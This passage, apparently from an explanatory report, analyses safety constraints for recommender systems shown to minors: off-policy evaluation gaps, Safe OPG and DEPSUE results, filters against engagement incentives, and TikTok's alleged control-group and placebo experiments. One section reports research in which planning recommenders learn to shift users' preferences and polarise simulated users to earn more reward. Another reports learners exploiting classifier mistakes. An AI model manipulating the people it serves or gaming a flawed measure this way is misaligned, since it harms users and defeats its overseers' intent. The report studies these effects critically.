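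*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of interval estimate as a natural test to apply before deployment. A narrow interval above the old policy's value suggests deployment is safe, while a wide one means the data cannot support a confident claim.

### Items the old policy never showed

Reweighting fails for items that are missing from the log. Suppose a new policy would show the cartoon half the time and the unlabelled upload the other half. The old policy never showed the upload, so only the cartoon contributes to the estimate. The estimate is 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15, but the true value is 0.35.

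*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the estimate of the new policy's reward is too low by exactly the reward that policy would earn from items the old one never showed in a given context. More data from the old policy doesn't reduce the error.

When the reward is watch time, the error makes the platform cautious, because items the old feed never showed appear worthless. The same error is dangerous when the platform estimates harm. Suppose the platform counts 1 for each unsuitable video shown to a minor, and the old feed's mask blocked every such video. The log then contains no unsuitable showings to minors, so a new policy that would show them the horror clip half the time has an estimated harm of zero. A better mask leaves fewer of these showings in the log, and so less evidence of what would happen without the mask.

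Sachdeva and colleagues compare forbidding unseen items, predicting their rewards, and limiting how often a policy may choose them, and found the limit particularly effective. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) extends the prediction approach by using the features of new items. For example, a log may contain thumbnails with a large title and others with the title at the bottom, but none with both. The method estimates the value of the new combination from its parts, allowing for some interactions between them. It also has a setting for how readily the policy picks new items.

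This is sensible for predicting clicks on thumbnails but risky for predicting suitability, because a familiar cartoon character and a kitchen knife might each appear in harmless videos but be disturbing together.

### Safe Off-Policy Policy Gradient

*Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* builds the lower bound into training. Its method, Safe Off-Policy Policy Gradient (Safe OPG), looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward that satisfies

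P(V(π) > C) ≥ 1 − δ

where V(π) is the policy's true average reward and C is the floor. Since V(π) is unknown, the method requires the lower bound from off-policy evaluation to exceed C. It divides the log in half, trains on the first half and computes the bound on the second, because the bound is valid only if the policy is independent of the data that test it.

During training, a penalty λ pulls the new policy towards the old one's successful choices. After each training step, the method updates it:

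λ ← max(0, λ − η · (lower bound − C))

λ rises when the lower bound is below the floor, which makes the policy imitate the old one more closely, and falls when the bound is comfortably above it. This penalty settles during training, before any user sees the policy, whereas the self-adjusting penalties described earlier swing back and forth while people use the system. However, the two halves of the log are not fully separate, because the second half sets λ, and λ influences the policy over 10,000 training steps.

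The main experiment simulated a film recommender using about a million MovieLens ratings. The researchers drew 800 films that the old policy could recommend and 200 new ones that it could not. A neural network trained on the ratings supplied the "true" chance that each user would like each film. The floor was 95% of the old policy's average reward. They tried seven old policies, from worse than random to nearly optimal, with 500,000 logged recommendations and 30 runs for each.

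The comparison included two standard methods that predict rewards, one of them with deliberately cautious predictions. All the methods had an added incentive to explore. The totals over the 210 runs were:

| Method | Runs below the floor | Worst result, relative to the old policy | Runs where new films got over 10% of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83 | 68% | 91 |
| Standard, cautious predictions | 47 | 82% | 31 |
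| Safe OPG, deployed once | 0 | 97% | 30 |
| Safe OPG, five deployments | 5 | 94% | 103 |

The first standard method overestimated the new films, so it failed mostly when the old policy was good. The cautious one failed mostly when the old policy was poor, because it relied too heavily on familiar films. Safe OPG with one deployment never failed, but it rarely chose new films. They made up more than 10% of its choices in 30 runs, 28 of which used the same old policy. With the other six old policies, this happened in two of 180 runs.

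Most of this caution arises because off-policy evaluation assigns new films a value of zero. A policy that otherwise copies the old one can therefore give new films at most 5% of recommendations before its estimated value falls below the floor, and the safety margin lowers that limit further. A policy can recommend more new films only if it chooses better than the old one among the familiar films.

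An ordinary check after training would not have been a reliable substitute. The researchers used off-policy evaluation to judge whether the policies from the two standard methods beat the old one. A check based on predicted rewards approved every policy that was worse than the old one. Reweighting approved 10% of the bad policies from the first method and 32% of those from the second. It also rejected 78% of the good policies from the first method and 42% of those from the second.

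### Relaxing the limit over several deployments

The paper's staged version, called DEPSUE, trains and deploys a policy several times. The k-th policy must satisfy

lower bound for policy k + measured rewards of policies 1 to k − 1 > k · C

Suppose the old policy earned 0.30 per recommendation, so the floor is 0.285. If the first new policy earns 0.32, the second needs a lower bound of only 2 × 0.285 − 0.32 = 0.25. Each deployment can also add showings of new films to the log, which gives later estimates more data on those films.

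With five deployments, new films got more than 10% of recommendations in 103 runs instead of 30. According to the paper's main text, the staged method always satisfied the limit, but the detailed results list five failures in 210 runs, all when the old policy was good. There were no failures with two deployments. By design, the second policy in the example is also allowed to earn less than the floor, because the first one earned more. The same kind of offsetting weakens limits on a running total. It is acceptable for revenue but not for a child's exposure to pornography.

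A second experiment used Wikipedia documents, with 8,000 familiar labels and 2,000 new ones to recommend. Both standard methods fell below the floor in all 90 runs. DEPSUE with five deployments fell below it in two, and it gave new labels 2% to 11% of recommendations, depending on the old policy. A much simpler method followed the old policy 95% of the time and picked new labels at random for the other 5%. It never fell below the floor, because it keeps 95% of the old reward even if the new labels earn nothing. When the old policy was nearly optimal, it also explored more than DEPSUE, 5% against 2.4%.

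### A floor on a second measure

In 2019, researchers at Facebook, now Meta, put the floor on something other than the reward. Daulton, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints*, wanted to raise the quality of uploaded videos without making uploads less reliable. A higher-quality file takes longer to send, so the connection is more likely to fail and the user is more likely to give up. Their limit applies to every upload:

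E[c | x, a] ≥ (1 − α) · E[c | x, b]

where c is 1 if the upload succeeds, a is the quality that the learner chooses and b is the quality that the old policy would have chosen for the same context x. The algorithm draws one plausible model from its current uncertainty, discards every quality level that breaks the limit under that model, and picks the best of the rest.

The limit applied to each upload because an average could hide harm to some users. For instance, reliability might stay the same for low-quality videos and fall for high-quality ones. In a simulation with 100 actions, an algorithm with a cumulative floor ended up breaking the per-round limit more than 40% of the time at the looser settings. A strict per-round version stayed within the limit but hardly departed from the old policy. The proposed algorithm eventually met the limit with high probability, but broke it slightly more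 often early on.

Daulton and colleagues then ran live tests on a service that handled millions of uploads a day. Every version of ordinary Thompson sampling made uploads less reliable, while many settings of the new algorithm improved both quality and reliability. They acknowledge that if the old policy treats some groups badly, this kind of limit preserves the unfairness.

### Staged rollouts

Companies usually combine these statistical checks with a gradual release. A new policy first has to do well on past data. It then serves a small share of users, and engineers increase the share in steps if the results remain good. Wu and colleagues describe tests on a small share of traffic as standard practice, and Jagerman and colleagues describe periodic deployment after a successful evaluation the same way. Roblox, for example, ran a live test of its thumbnail system before launching it.

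Starting the new policy on a small share of traffic limits losses. If 10% of traffic goes to the new policy, the platform cannot lose more than 10% of its revenue, even if the new policy earns nothing. For unsuitable content, a small first stage reduces the number of children exposed but not the harm to each of them.

Suppose a platform has 10 million users under 18, and a fault in the new policy would show pornography to one in 10,000 of them each day. A 1% rollout would expose about ten children a day, and a full release about 1,000. Starting with the rollout prevents the wider exposure only if somebody notices those ten cases, which would hardly affect average watch time. Reviewers who checked one day's feeds for 1,000 randomly chosen children in the test would have about a 10% chance of finding a case, and would need to check about 30,000 to have a 95% chance.

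Short tests without failures can therefore be falsely reassuring. None of Cheng's conservative learners broke its limit in any test, but Cheng notes that zero failures in 256 runs of one setting is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.16%. Starting a rollout with adults wouldn't help much either, because it wouldn't test the mask for minors.

### Why a floor on watch time does not protect a child

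Suppose an app has 1,000 users, 100 of them under 18, and everyone watches for 30 minutes a day. A new policy leaves 990 feeds unchanged but fills the feeds of ten 13-year-olds with horror clips, and those ten now watch for 90 minutes. The average rises to

(990 × 30 + 10 × 90)/1,000 = 30.6 minutes

Because of the forbidden videos, the new policy passes even with a tolerance of zero. It would still pass if the floor were applied to each user separately, because nobody watches less than before and the ten children watch three times as much.

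The floor can also prevent a platform from removing the horror clips. If the policy that shows them becomes the new baseline, removing them lowers average watch time by about 2%, and a platform with a tolerance of 1% would have to reject that change.

### A floor on a safety measure for minors

The obvious remedy is to measure unsuitable exposure instead. Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Policy learning under constraint*, provide a model from medicine. Their method looks for the treatment policy with the best main outcome, provided that the probability of an adverse event is no more than α above its level under a default treatment. For a feed, the equivalent is

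h(new policy) ≤ h(old policy) + α

where h is the share of recommendations to minors that are unsuitable. In the example, h rises from 0 to 10%, because ten of the 100 minors see nothing but horror. The new policy fails at any sensible tolerance, however much watch time it adds. Measured over all 1,000 users the share would be only 1%, so the platform should calculate it for minors separately.

Using the old policy as the standard is still a weakness. If one in 1,000 of its recommendations to minors is unsuitable, the new policy can keep that rate even when the tolerance is set to zero. Small tolerances also add up when each new policy becomes the next baseline. With a tolerance (α) of 0.0001 and a release every week, the permitted share of unsuitable recommendations could rise from 0.1% to 0.62% in a year. A fixed ceiling on that share avoids both problems, and the platform can lower it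 as its filters improve.

The limit in medicine is also an average over patients, so a platform could meet the equivalent limit while a few children still saw mostly unsuitable videos. A separate limit for each context, like the one Daulton and colleagues used for uploads, would prevent this if the contexts were narrow enough. But narrow contexts contain little data, so a platform would probably need limits for each age group and an alert for any child whose feed contains repeated violations.

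Reviewers can judge whether a video is suitable without showing it to any child, whereas a platform can't measure watch time until children see the video. The platform can therefore run the new policy in the background, record what it would have recommended to minors, and send a random sample to reviewers. This avoids the blind spot in off-policy evaluation, because the sample includes items that the old policy never showed. As when approving a channel, about 3,000 checks that find nothing unsuitable would be enough for a 0.1% limit.

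The background test has to continue after release, because a live learner changes its choices as children respond. The test is also less informative about harm from repetition, because reviewers can count the melancholy videos in a proposed feed but cannot tell how a teenager would feel after watching them or what the learner would recommend next.

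## Where engagement objectives and safety filters conflict

Rewarding a recommender for watches encourages it to show a horror clip to a 13-year-old who is likely to watch it. The safety filter has to counteract this incentive, because the recommender's reward increases each time an unsuitable video gets through and is watched.

Platforms reward watching because they sell advertising. The *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, June 2026) noted that substantially all of Meta's 2024 revenue came from advertisers, and that Meta must maintain or increase engagement to keep that revenue. Massachusetts's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025) against TikTok quotes product leaders who called "stay time" a core metric, and an internal description of an algorithm that "doesn't care about the content". Massachusetts selected those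 quotations as the plaintiff, and TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, said publicly in April 2023 that the company's goal was not to maximise time spent.

### How optimisation finds the gaps in a filter

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) cites a 2018 note by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. He observed that wherever a platform draws the line on what it allows, people engage more with content the closer it gets to that line, even when they later say they disliked it.

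Suppose a video with risk score s has a watch rate of 0.30 + 0.60s. If the mask removes everything above 0.5, the most watchable video left has a risk score of 0.5 and a watch rate of 0.60. With a cut-off of 0.2, those figures fall to 0.2 and 0.42. The stricter mask makes the feed milder, but in both cases the learner fills it with the riskiest videos allowed.

A permissive filter threshold can let through a lot of harmful material. According to The Tech Oversight Project's *Meta's Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025), a campaign group's summary of a court filing, plaintiffs claim that Meta's classifiers automatically deleted posts glorifying self-harm only when they were 94% certain of a violation. If the scores were calibrated, 93 of every 100 posts scoring 0.93 broke the rules but were not automatically deleted. A high threshold for deletion is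 defensible because a wrong deletion silences somebody. Wrongly leaving a post out of a child's recommendations does much less damage, so that threshold can be far lower.

Optimisation also favours the classifier's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 videos pass the filter, including ten horror clips it should have blocked, and the other 990 are as appealing as the cartoon. Random picks would show one of the horror clips 1% of the time. An ε-greedy learner with ε at 0.1 would show one about 90% of the time once it had learned how appealing they are. That corresponds to a k of about 900 in the earlier formula for the unsuitable share of a feed, compared with 10 in the earlier example.

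A better classifier that missed five clips instead of ten would double the average wait before the learner first showed one, from 1,000 rounds to 2,000. Afterwards the share would still be about 90%. (A real feed would move on to similar clips instead of repeating one.)

Moderation can miss many videos. TikTok's public report for April to June 2021 gave a 97.6% "proactive removal rate" for videos that broke its rules on minors' safety, but this rate covers only videos that TikTok caught. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts alleges that, according to internal estimates, moderation missed about 33% of content involving sexual solicitation of minors and 39% of content involving physical abuse of minors.

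Old engagement data can also undo a feed reset. TikTok has a "Refresh" button for people who want to escape a narrow feed. The state alleges that the reset lasted for only 200 videos, and that the system then went back to using the person's full viewing history. A teenager who watches 200 short videos a day would be back in the old feed by the next day.

### What filtering costs a platform

Field experiments on offensive posts have produced very different estimates of how much a filter reduces engagement. None focused on children, so they are only indirect evidence about a minor's feed.

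Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, worked with Grüning and Katsaros on two trials of content filters, each covering 100,000 users. In the 2022 trial, the filter hid a comment only after somebody reported it, and views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. In the second trial, which began in November 2023, software scored posts and comments for toxicity as soon as people wrote them, and hid any that scored 0.70 or more from the newsfeeds of half the users.

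In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people for an experiment using a browser extension, which needs no help from platforms. For six weeks, the extension hid Facebook, Twitter and YouTube text scoring above 0.3 for toxicity from a randomly chosen group of participants.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) tested a blunter change on an Indian platform similar to TikTok. Two million users got randomly chosen posts instead of a personalised feed, while six million kept the usual algorithm.

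| Experiment | Exposure | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Grüning and Katsaros, second trial | Views of offensive posts down 95% | No significant change in visits, viewing or posting |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Average toxicity of text down 73% | Facebook time down 9.2%; advertisements seen down 27% on Facebook and 6% on Twitter |
| Kalra | Toxic posts viewed down 27% | Time down 35% |

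The Nextdoor filter removed a much smaller share of material than the browser extension did. About one in 1,750 posts that Nextdoor's control group viewed was offensive, whereas the extension hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies it handled. Nextdoor's filter had so little to remove that it could hardly change how often people visited.

The Nextdoor results also do not rule out a loss large enough to matter to a business. The 95% confidence interval for the change in visits, calculated from the published averages and test statistics, is −2.6% to +1.1%. For advertisements viewed, the best estimate is a fall of 4.7%, with an interval of −11% to +1.5%.

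Kalra's 35% does not measure the loss a safety filter would cause, because random delivery also removed the harmless videos that each person liked. Random delivery also showed some users more toxic posts. Those who had previously seen the fewest saw about 13 a month, compared with 10 for similar users in the control group. A child who has only watched cartoons could be affected in the same way.

Some of the lost time goes to other platforms. Participants in the browser study spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 1.8 more on related sites where the extension hid nothing. In Kalra's survey, the most affected users also switched to other apps. If only one platform filters, it may lose users without protecting them, which is an argument for rules that apply to all platforms.

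These results are mostly short-term. Kalra measured results over one month, and the browser study covered six weeks. Nextdoor followed a smaller sample for 200 days and found results similar to those of the main trial. None of the experiments ran long enough to show whether a safer feed keeps teenagers using the service, or keeps their parents' trust, for years.

Meta has tested a protection directly on teenagers. Project Daisy hid like counts on Facebook and Instagram, which changed how posts were displayed but not which posts were chosen. According to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), revenue and engagement measures fell while teenagers' well-being improved. Meta launched the feature on Instagram in May 2021 but left it off by default.

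The measured loss of engagement also depends on which users the platform counts. In the earlier example of an app where ten of the 100 minors had feeds full of horror clips, removing the clips cuts total watch time by about 2%, but minors' watch time by 17%. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts alleges that TikTok set a "guardrail" for a screen-time dashboard, under which the dashboard could reduce minors' time on the app by at most 5%. A platform that applied the same guardrail to a content filter would reject the filter in this example, and would tend to approve only filters that removed little of what minors watch.

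### Why platforms keep exploring

Exploration can also reduce engagement at first, but platforms have evidence that it has benefits later. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024), a YouTube study, cites 2021 work by Chen and colleagues as showing that helping users find new interests is closely tied to their long-term experience. The YouTube study also includes a long live test of a system that adjusts the variety in a feed according to whether the user seems to want something new or familiar.

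To measure the long-term benefit of a larger library, Su and colleagues hid a random share of the videos from some users for four weeks. Each day, they counted the people who had interactions that a model, based on satisfaction surveys, predicted they would rate well. That number fell, and the loss grew over time and was roughly proportional to the loss of discoverable videos.

The reserved slots for new videos also had lasting effects. Over three months, the exploring arm had about 50% more videos that reached 10,000, one million or ten million positive interactions. In a separate six-week test, a ranking system based on Thompson sampling raised the number of satisfied daily users, and people responded positively to 1.25% more topics.

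These results give platforms a good reason to explore, though they can limit exploration in children's feeds to reviewed videos. In the library experiment, users also became less satisfied when videos disappeared at random, which suggests that even a platform that cares only about long-term use has a reason to avoid blocking harmless videos.

### When fewer choices keep people longer

Standard bandit theory assumes that a user stays for every round, however poor the recommendations. Bastani, Harsha and colleagues drop this assumption in *Sequential Learning of Product Recommendations with Customer Disengagement*. They studied an airline's email offers to 130,510 members of its loyalty scheme. The relevance of the previous offer had about three times as much weight in predicting a click as the relevance of the current one, which suggests that a poor offer makes people ignore the next. The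 study was not randomised, so other differences between customers may explain part of the effect.

Bastani and colleagues model customers who may leave after a poor recommendation. No algorithm can keep every customer, because a new customer's tastes are unknown at first. Standard bandit algorithms do especially badly because they keep trying items that are likely to be irrelevant. The paper proves that under these algorithms, the chance that any given customer leaves approaches 1 as the time horizon T grows.

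The Constrained Bandit algorithm first chooses a varied set of items that a large share of customers should find acceptable, then explores only within that set. In simulations using MovieLens film ratings, customers stayed engaged for up to 80% longer than with standard methods. People with unusual tastes lose out, because the items they would like best may not be in the set.

This is an argument that limits can serve engagement, but the method picks items for their appeal, not their suitability. Suppose the 13-year-old has a 5% chance of leaving for good after each skipped video. The child would leave after an average of 1/(0.05 × 0.70), or about 29 videos, on a feed of cartoons, and after 200 on a feed of horror clips. The method would therefore favor the horror clip for the restricted set.

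If each showing of the clip also carried a 3% chance that a parent would notice and delete the app, the two feeds would last about equally long. If the chance were higher, the cartoon feed would last longer. Keeping unsuitable videos out therefore helps engagement only if people notice them and leave often enough.

### Learners that change what users like

Rewarding long-term engagement instead of the next watch would discourage feeds that drive people away, but it creates another danger, because a learner that plans ahead can get more reward by changing the user's tastes. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) calls this user tampering.

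Suppose a mildly frightening series has a watch rate of 0.20 for its first three episodes, then 0.50 once the viewer acquires a taste for it. The cartoon stays at 0.30. A learner that considers only the next video shows the cartoon. Over 20 videos, the series would get 3 × 0.20 + 17 × 0.50 = 9.1 watches on average, compared with 6 for the cartoon, so a learner that plans ahead chooses the series.

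In Kasirzadeh and Evans's causal diagram of this mechanism, a recommendation can affect the user's hidden preferences, which affect later clicks, and the clicks provide the reward. In a 2021 simulation, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, recommended political content to artificial users. It consistently learned to polarise them early on, because this made their later choices easier to satisfy.

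The researchers designed the simulated users with opinions that could shift. The experiment therefore shows that an ordinary learning algorithm will exploit such shifts if they exist, but it doesn't show how easily real people's tastes change. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that the experiment was also far smaller than a real recommendation problem.

Field evidence is mixed. Kalra estimated that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing of them by only 0.16%, and found no detectable change in political attitudes. Nextdoor's filter did not reduce the number of offensive posts people wrote. In the browser study, however, people who saw less toxic text wrote posts and comments that were 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less on Twitter. None of these studies tested teenagers, whose tastes may be easier to change.

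A mask restricts what a planning learner can show a child, but the learner can still steer the child towards permitted items that are almost unsuitable. Caps on repeated exposure would make that harder.

### Is unsafe content bad for business?

Platforms argue that safety is in their own interest because unsafe content drives away users and advertisers. Some internal evidence supports this. The US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes a 2023 Instagram presentation that called problematic use a "driver of churn". Teenagers who reported that the app interfered with their lives were 2.1 times more likely to delete it. But this is a correlation, and it concerns overuse more than unsuitable videos.

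According to The Tech Oversight Project, Meta's growth team calculated in 2020 that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year if it made teenagers' accounts private by default. The estimate comes from the case in which school districts filed *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). RNZ (2025) reports a further allegation that Meta knew optimising for teenage engagement served teenagers more harmful content, and optimised for it anyway.

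Meta's spokesman said the claims relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", according to KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege*. The underlying documents were not public then, so outsiders could not check the context.

Advertisers seem to discipline platforms only weakly. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues note that many advertisers raised concerns about Twitter after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. The average price of a thousand ad views fell from $1.75 that year to $0.68 in 2023, but rose to $2.23 in 2024. Advertisers may also not know what appears next to their ads.

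Users also don't always leave when the content gets worse, and they can engage more with posts they dislike. In a survey experiment with 4,120 people, the same researchers found that those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, even though doing so earned them nothing. They also found some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one.

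The business argument is therefore most convincing for content that shocks parents or advertisers, such as pornography in a child's feed, and much weaker for borderline videos that hold a child's attention without drawing complaints. Penalties can change this, and SBS reported that US states would seek about $200 billion from Meta if they won their trial in 2026.

### Changing the reward and who can overrule it

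One remedy is to reward something other than watching. *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022) finds that people who build recommenders rely heavily on numerical measures, and recommends regular user studies and longer investigations. Surveys can identify videos that people regret watching.

Suppose the reward is the watch rate multiplied by the share of viewers who are glad they watched. If that share is 90% for the cartoon and 25% for the horror clip, the cartoon scores higher, 0.27 to 0.225. But if half of the children are glad they watched the horror clip, its score rises to 0.45. In the toxic-content survey, people found a hateful post less entertaining than a similar neutral one but a profane post more entertaining, so rewarding satisfaction would discourage only the hateful post. Few viewers answer surveys, so a platform has to predict the other answers, and a learner can exploit errors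 in those predictions just as it exploits a classifier's errors. Surveys can improve the ranking of permitted videos, but they can't replace the mask.

A platform could also give minors a separate objective. According to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, TikTok's digital well-being team recommended a non-personalised feed as a high priority in its 2022 strategy, but Chew blocked it because of its "negative business impact". Kalra's results suggest that it was reasonable to expect a large drop in use, and that such a feed would still need a mask.

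A milder version would keep personalisation but stop rewarding extra minutes, so that a child who watched two cartoons and left would count as a success. This would cost money, and the state puts TikTok's 2022 advertising revenue from US users aged 13 to 17 at about $2 billion. Platforms would also need to know who is a minor, and teenagers who found the feed boring would have a reason to claim to be adults. But different rules by age are clearly feasible, since Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China, limits some minors to 40 minutes a day.

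Safety teams could have a veto over decisions like these. At Meta, Zuckerberg has had the final say. The Washington State Attorney General quotes an email that a vice president sent Zuckerberg after he vetoed one proposal: "I don't think it's the right call given the risks". One objection to a safety team veto is that a team judged only on harm will block too much. A fair test of its work would also count the harmless videos it withholds.

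A veto over launches alone would not be enough, because a company can weaken the protections it does launch. The Massachusetts complaint alleges that TikTok asked staff to find ways to add "friction" to the Refresh button so fewer people would use it. Users had to switch on Instagram's "Take a Break" reminder themselves. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified at trial that the reminder was "designed to fail" and compared it to an airbag that drivers must turn on for every journey (Fortune, 2026).

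Instagram's director of product design conceded at the same trial that the company knew fewer people would use such tools if they were off by default. Nextdoor's filter was on by default in its 2022 test, and people used the switch to see all comments less than 1% of the times it appeared. A safety team therefore needs authority over defaults, thresholds and the learner's reward, as well as over launches. It also needs its own targets. Béjar testified that Meta had "no goals, no metrics" for detecting users it suspected were under 13 and checking their ages.

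## Live experiments that withheld a protection

Platforms usually measure the effect of a change with an A/B test, which gives the new version to some randomly chosen users and leaves a control group on the old one. When the change is a safety protection, the control group goes without it. In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that TikTok had run a test of this kind on about 15 million people in the US, including minors.

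### An A/B test as exploration

A bandit learner explores by trying items, while an A/B test explores by trying whole policies. Call the old feed policy A and the new one policy B. The platform assigns each user to A or B at random, waits, and compares the results:

estimated effect = (average outcome under B) − (average outcome under A)

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, taste and mood, so a difference between them too large to be chance must come from the policy. If the platform already has reason to think B is safer, keeping people on A is exploration in the sense used so far, because they get the option that looks worse on current evidence.

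The main difference is how the unprotected evenings are spread among children. Suppose the app in the running example caps melancholy videos at two in any ten, and tests the cap by switching it off 10% of the time. If the app chose at random for each child each evening, every child would go without the cap on about 36 evenings a year, mostly far apart. In a year-long A/B test, a tenth of the children would go without it every evening. The total number of unprotected evenings is the same, but the cap is meant to stop exposure from building up, and for those children it builds up all year. Platforms assign by user anyway, because they couldn't detect an effect that takes weeks to appear if the policy changed every evening.

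An ordinary A/B test keeps the share of users on each version fixed until it ends, whereas a bandit learner shows a bad option less often as evidence comes in. In a "backtest", a company that has released a new version to most users leaves a minority on the old one to keep measuring the difference.

### TikTok's control group

In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to stop feeds from filling up with repeated videos on harmful themes, which is also the purpose of an exposure cap. It kept about 10% of US users on the old version in a test that ran for up to a year. The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”* summarises Bloomberg's report, which draws on a court-sealed 14-page document from March 2023 that TikTok compiled after Bloomberg Businessweek asked about teenagers' safety on the app.

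One account in the control group belonged to a 16-year-old boy from New York state, who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok had selected the account at random on 25 January, according to *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026). The internal review covered the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks, or about 540 a day. It found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but did not break TikTok's rules, and that almost 10% broke them. TikTok's measures against filter bubbles (feeds that keep repeating one kind of content) "did not take effect on this user by design", according to the document.

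A limit on repetition targets videos like those in the 73%. The other group, roughly 750 videos, broke rules that applied to everyone, so moderation should have kept them out of his feed whether or not he was in the test. Being in the control group therefore explains at most part of what he saw.

Nobody has shown that the test caused his death. The review describes one feed, and there is no record of what the same boy would have seen with the protection on. Even a large average difference between the two groups would not show how the test affected one person. His parents sued TikTok for wrongful death in 2023, and a judge dismissed the case in 2025 on the ground that a US law, Section 230, gave the company immunity. An appeal is pending.

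Carville quotes the document's reason for withholding the protection: "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and core metrics. So measuring the effect on engagement was at least one purpose of the test. It is not public whether TikTok also measured how well the change reduced harmful repetition.

The review recommended cutting the control group to under 1% of users and the test to seven days. It noted that even 1% would leave at least 1.8 million US users without the update. (That implies 180 million users in total, compared with 150 million for the original test, so the two figures presumably come from different counts.) Testing on 1.8 million people for a week would mean about 13 million days of unprotected use, over 400 times less than the roughly 5.5 billion days from testing on 15 million people for a year.

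A former leader of a TikTok trust and safety team, who worked there during the test, told Bloomberg he had not known about it. He considered A/B tests normal but thought this one's control group was too large and should have excluded minors, and that the test should have left out content such as suicide videos. TikTok did not respond to those points directly, but called the 2022 test routine and said it had since refined its testing.

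### The senators' letter

On 19 August 2026 Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, and to Adam Presser, who runs its US joint venture. Their letter, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), relies on Bloomberg for its facts about the test. The senators add that when TikTok announced in December 2021 that it was testing ways to avoid clusters of similar content, it did not disclose that it would withhold the protection from a control group.

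The senators accepted that testing for effectiveness is common practice. They objected that TikTok seemed fixated on engagement, and that the control group included minors. Several of their 13 questions would help outsiders judge the experiment:

- how many minors were in each group, by age
- which measures TikTok used to evaluate the test
- whether it assessed the risks beforehand
- what it found about the protection's effectiveness
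- whether it still runs tests that withhold a protection from minors to measure engagement or revenue

The senators asked for answers by 1 September. TikTok did not immediately comment to reporters, according to Axios' *TikTok pressed by senators over experiment that withheld safety measures* (2026). *Blumenthal questions TikTok about safety features* (Roman, 2026) reported the day after the deadline that Blumenthal was demanding answers. Neither Bloomberg's nor Reuters' October report on New York's lawsuit mentions a reply.

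TikTok also withdrew in early September from a public roundtable on national security with the House Select Committee on China. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said the company wanted to avoid wider scrutiny of its child-safety practices (*TikTok Backs Out of House Meeting to Avoid Kids Safety Questions*, 2026).

TikTok could have disclosed the backtest earlier, when Chew testified to Congress about two weeks after the internal review or when the company sent written answers in May 2023. The Next Web reports that the written answers did not mention it. Asked how many user suicides it knew of, TikTok replied that it did not believe use of the platform had caused any.

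### New York's allegations of non-working controls

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued TikTok in 2024 and filed an amended complaint under seal at the end of August 2026. A judge ordered parts of it unsealed, and they became public on 7 October. Carville and Mekelburg (2026) report in *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* that the new claims about the control group are attributed to Bloomberg's article, so they do not independently confirm it. James argues that TikTok made the experience of users in such tests "less safe by design".

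The complaint also alleges a second set of experiments, according to *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026). In 2023, TikTok allegedly gave thousands of users, including teenagers and children, a version of its refresh tool that did nothing. These users believed they had reset their recommendations, but their feeds did not change. TikTok allegedly compared them with users of the working tool to study time on the site and advertising revenue.

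In an internal chat, a product manager for digital well-being allegedly objected that the feature was meant to give people transparency and control, and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that". TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. The case was still pending in October, so the claims about the refresh tool remain untested in court.

If the allegation is true, this experiment is harder to defend than withholding the protection from the control group. People in the control group did not know the protection existed, but people who pressed the button had asked for help and thought they had received it. A teenager who believes the feed has been reset has less reason to try something else, such as blocking accounts or closing the app.

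In medicine, a placebo separates the effect of a drug from the effect of believing in it. A placebo button could in principle show whether pressing it makes people feel better even if the feed stays the same, but time on site and revenue do not measure that. TikTok could have tested how strong a reset should be without giving anyone a fake button, by comparing a working version that lasted 200 videos with one that lasted 1,000.

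### Is the control group less safe?

In a court filing reported by Carville and Mekelburg, TikTok confirmed that its tests "may involve a portion of platform traffic that continued to receive the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for those users. It added in a statement that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to see how they work in the real world.

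The reply is right if the comparison is with the past, because users who stay on the old feed face the same risk as before. But the company had built a protection and was already giving it to 90% of users. If the protection worked, the company's decision left the control group less safe than everyone else. The control group lost nothing only if the protection did not work, and then the other 90% had no real protection either.

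The reply also depends on when the user joined the test, because keeping someone on an old version is different from taking away a protection they already have. The Next Web describes people held on the old version, while Carville describes a safeguard that TikTok switched off. The difference matters for an account that TikTok selected in January 2022, after it had released the change. TikTok could settle the question by publishing the test's design.

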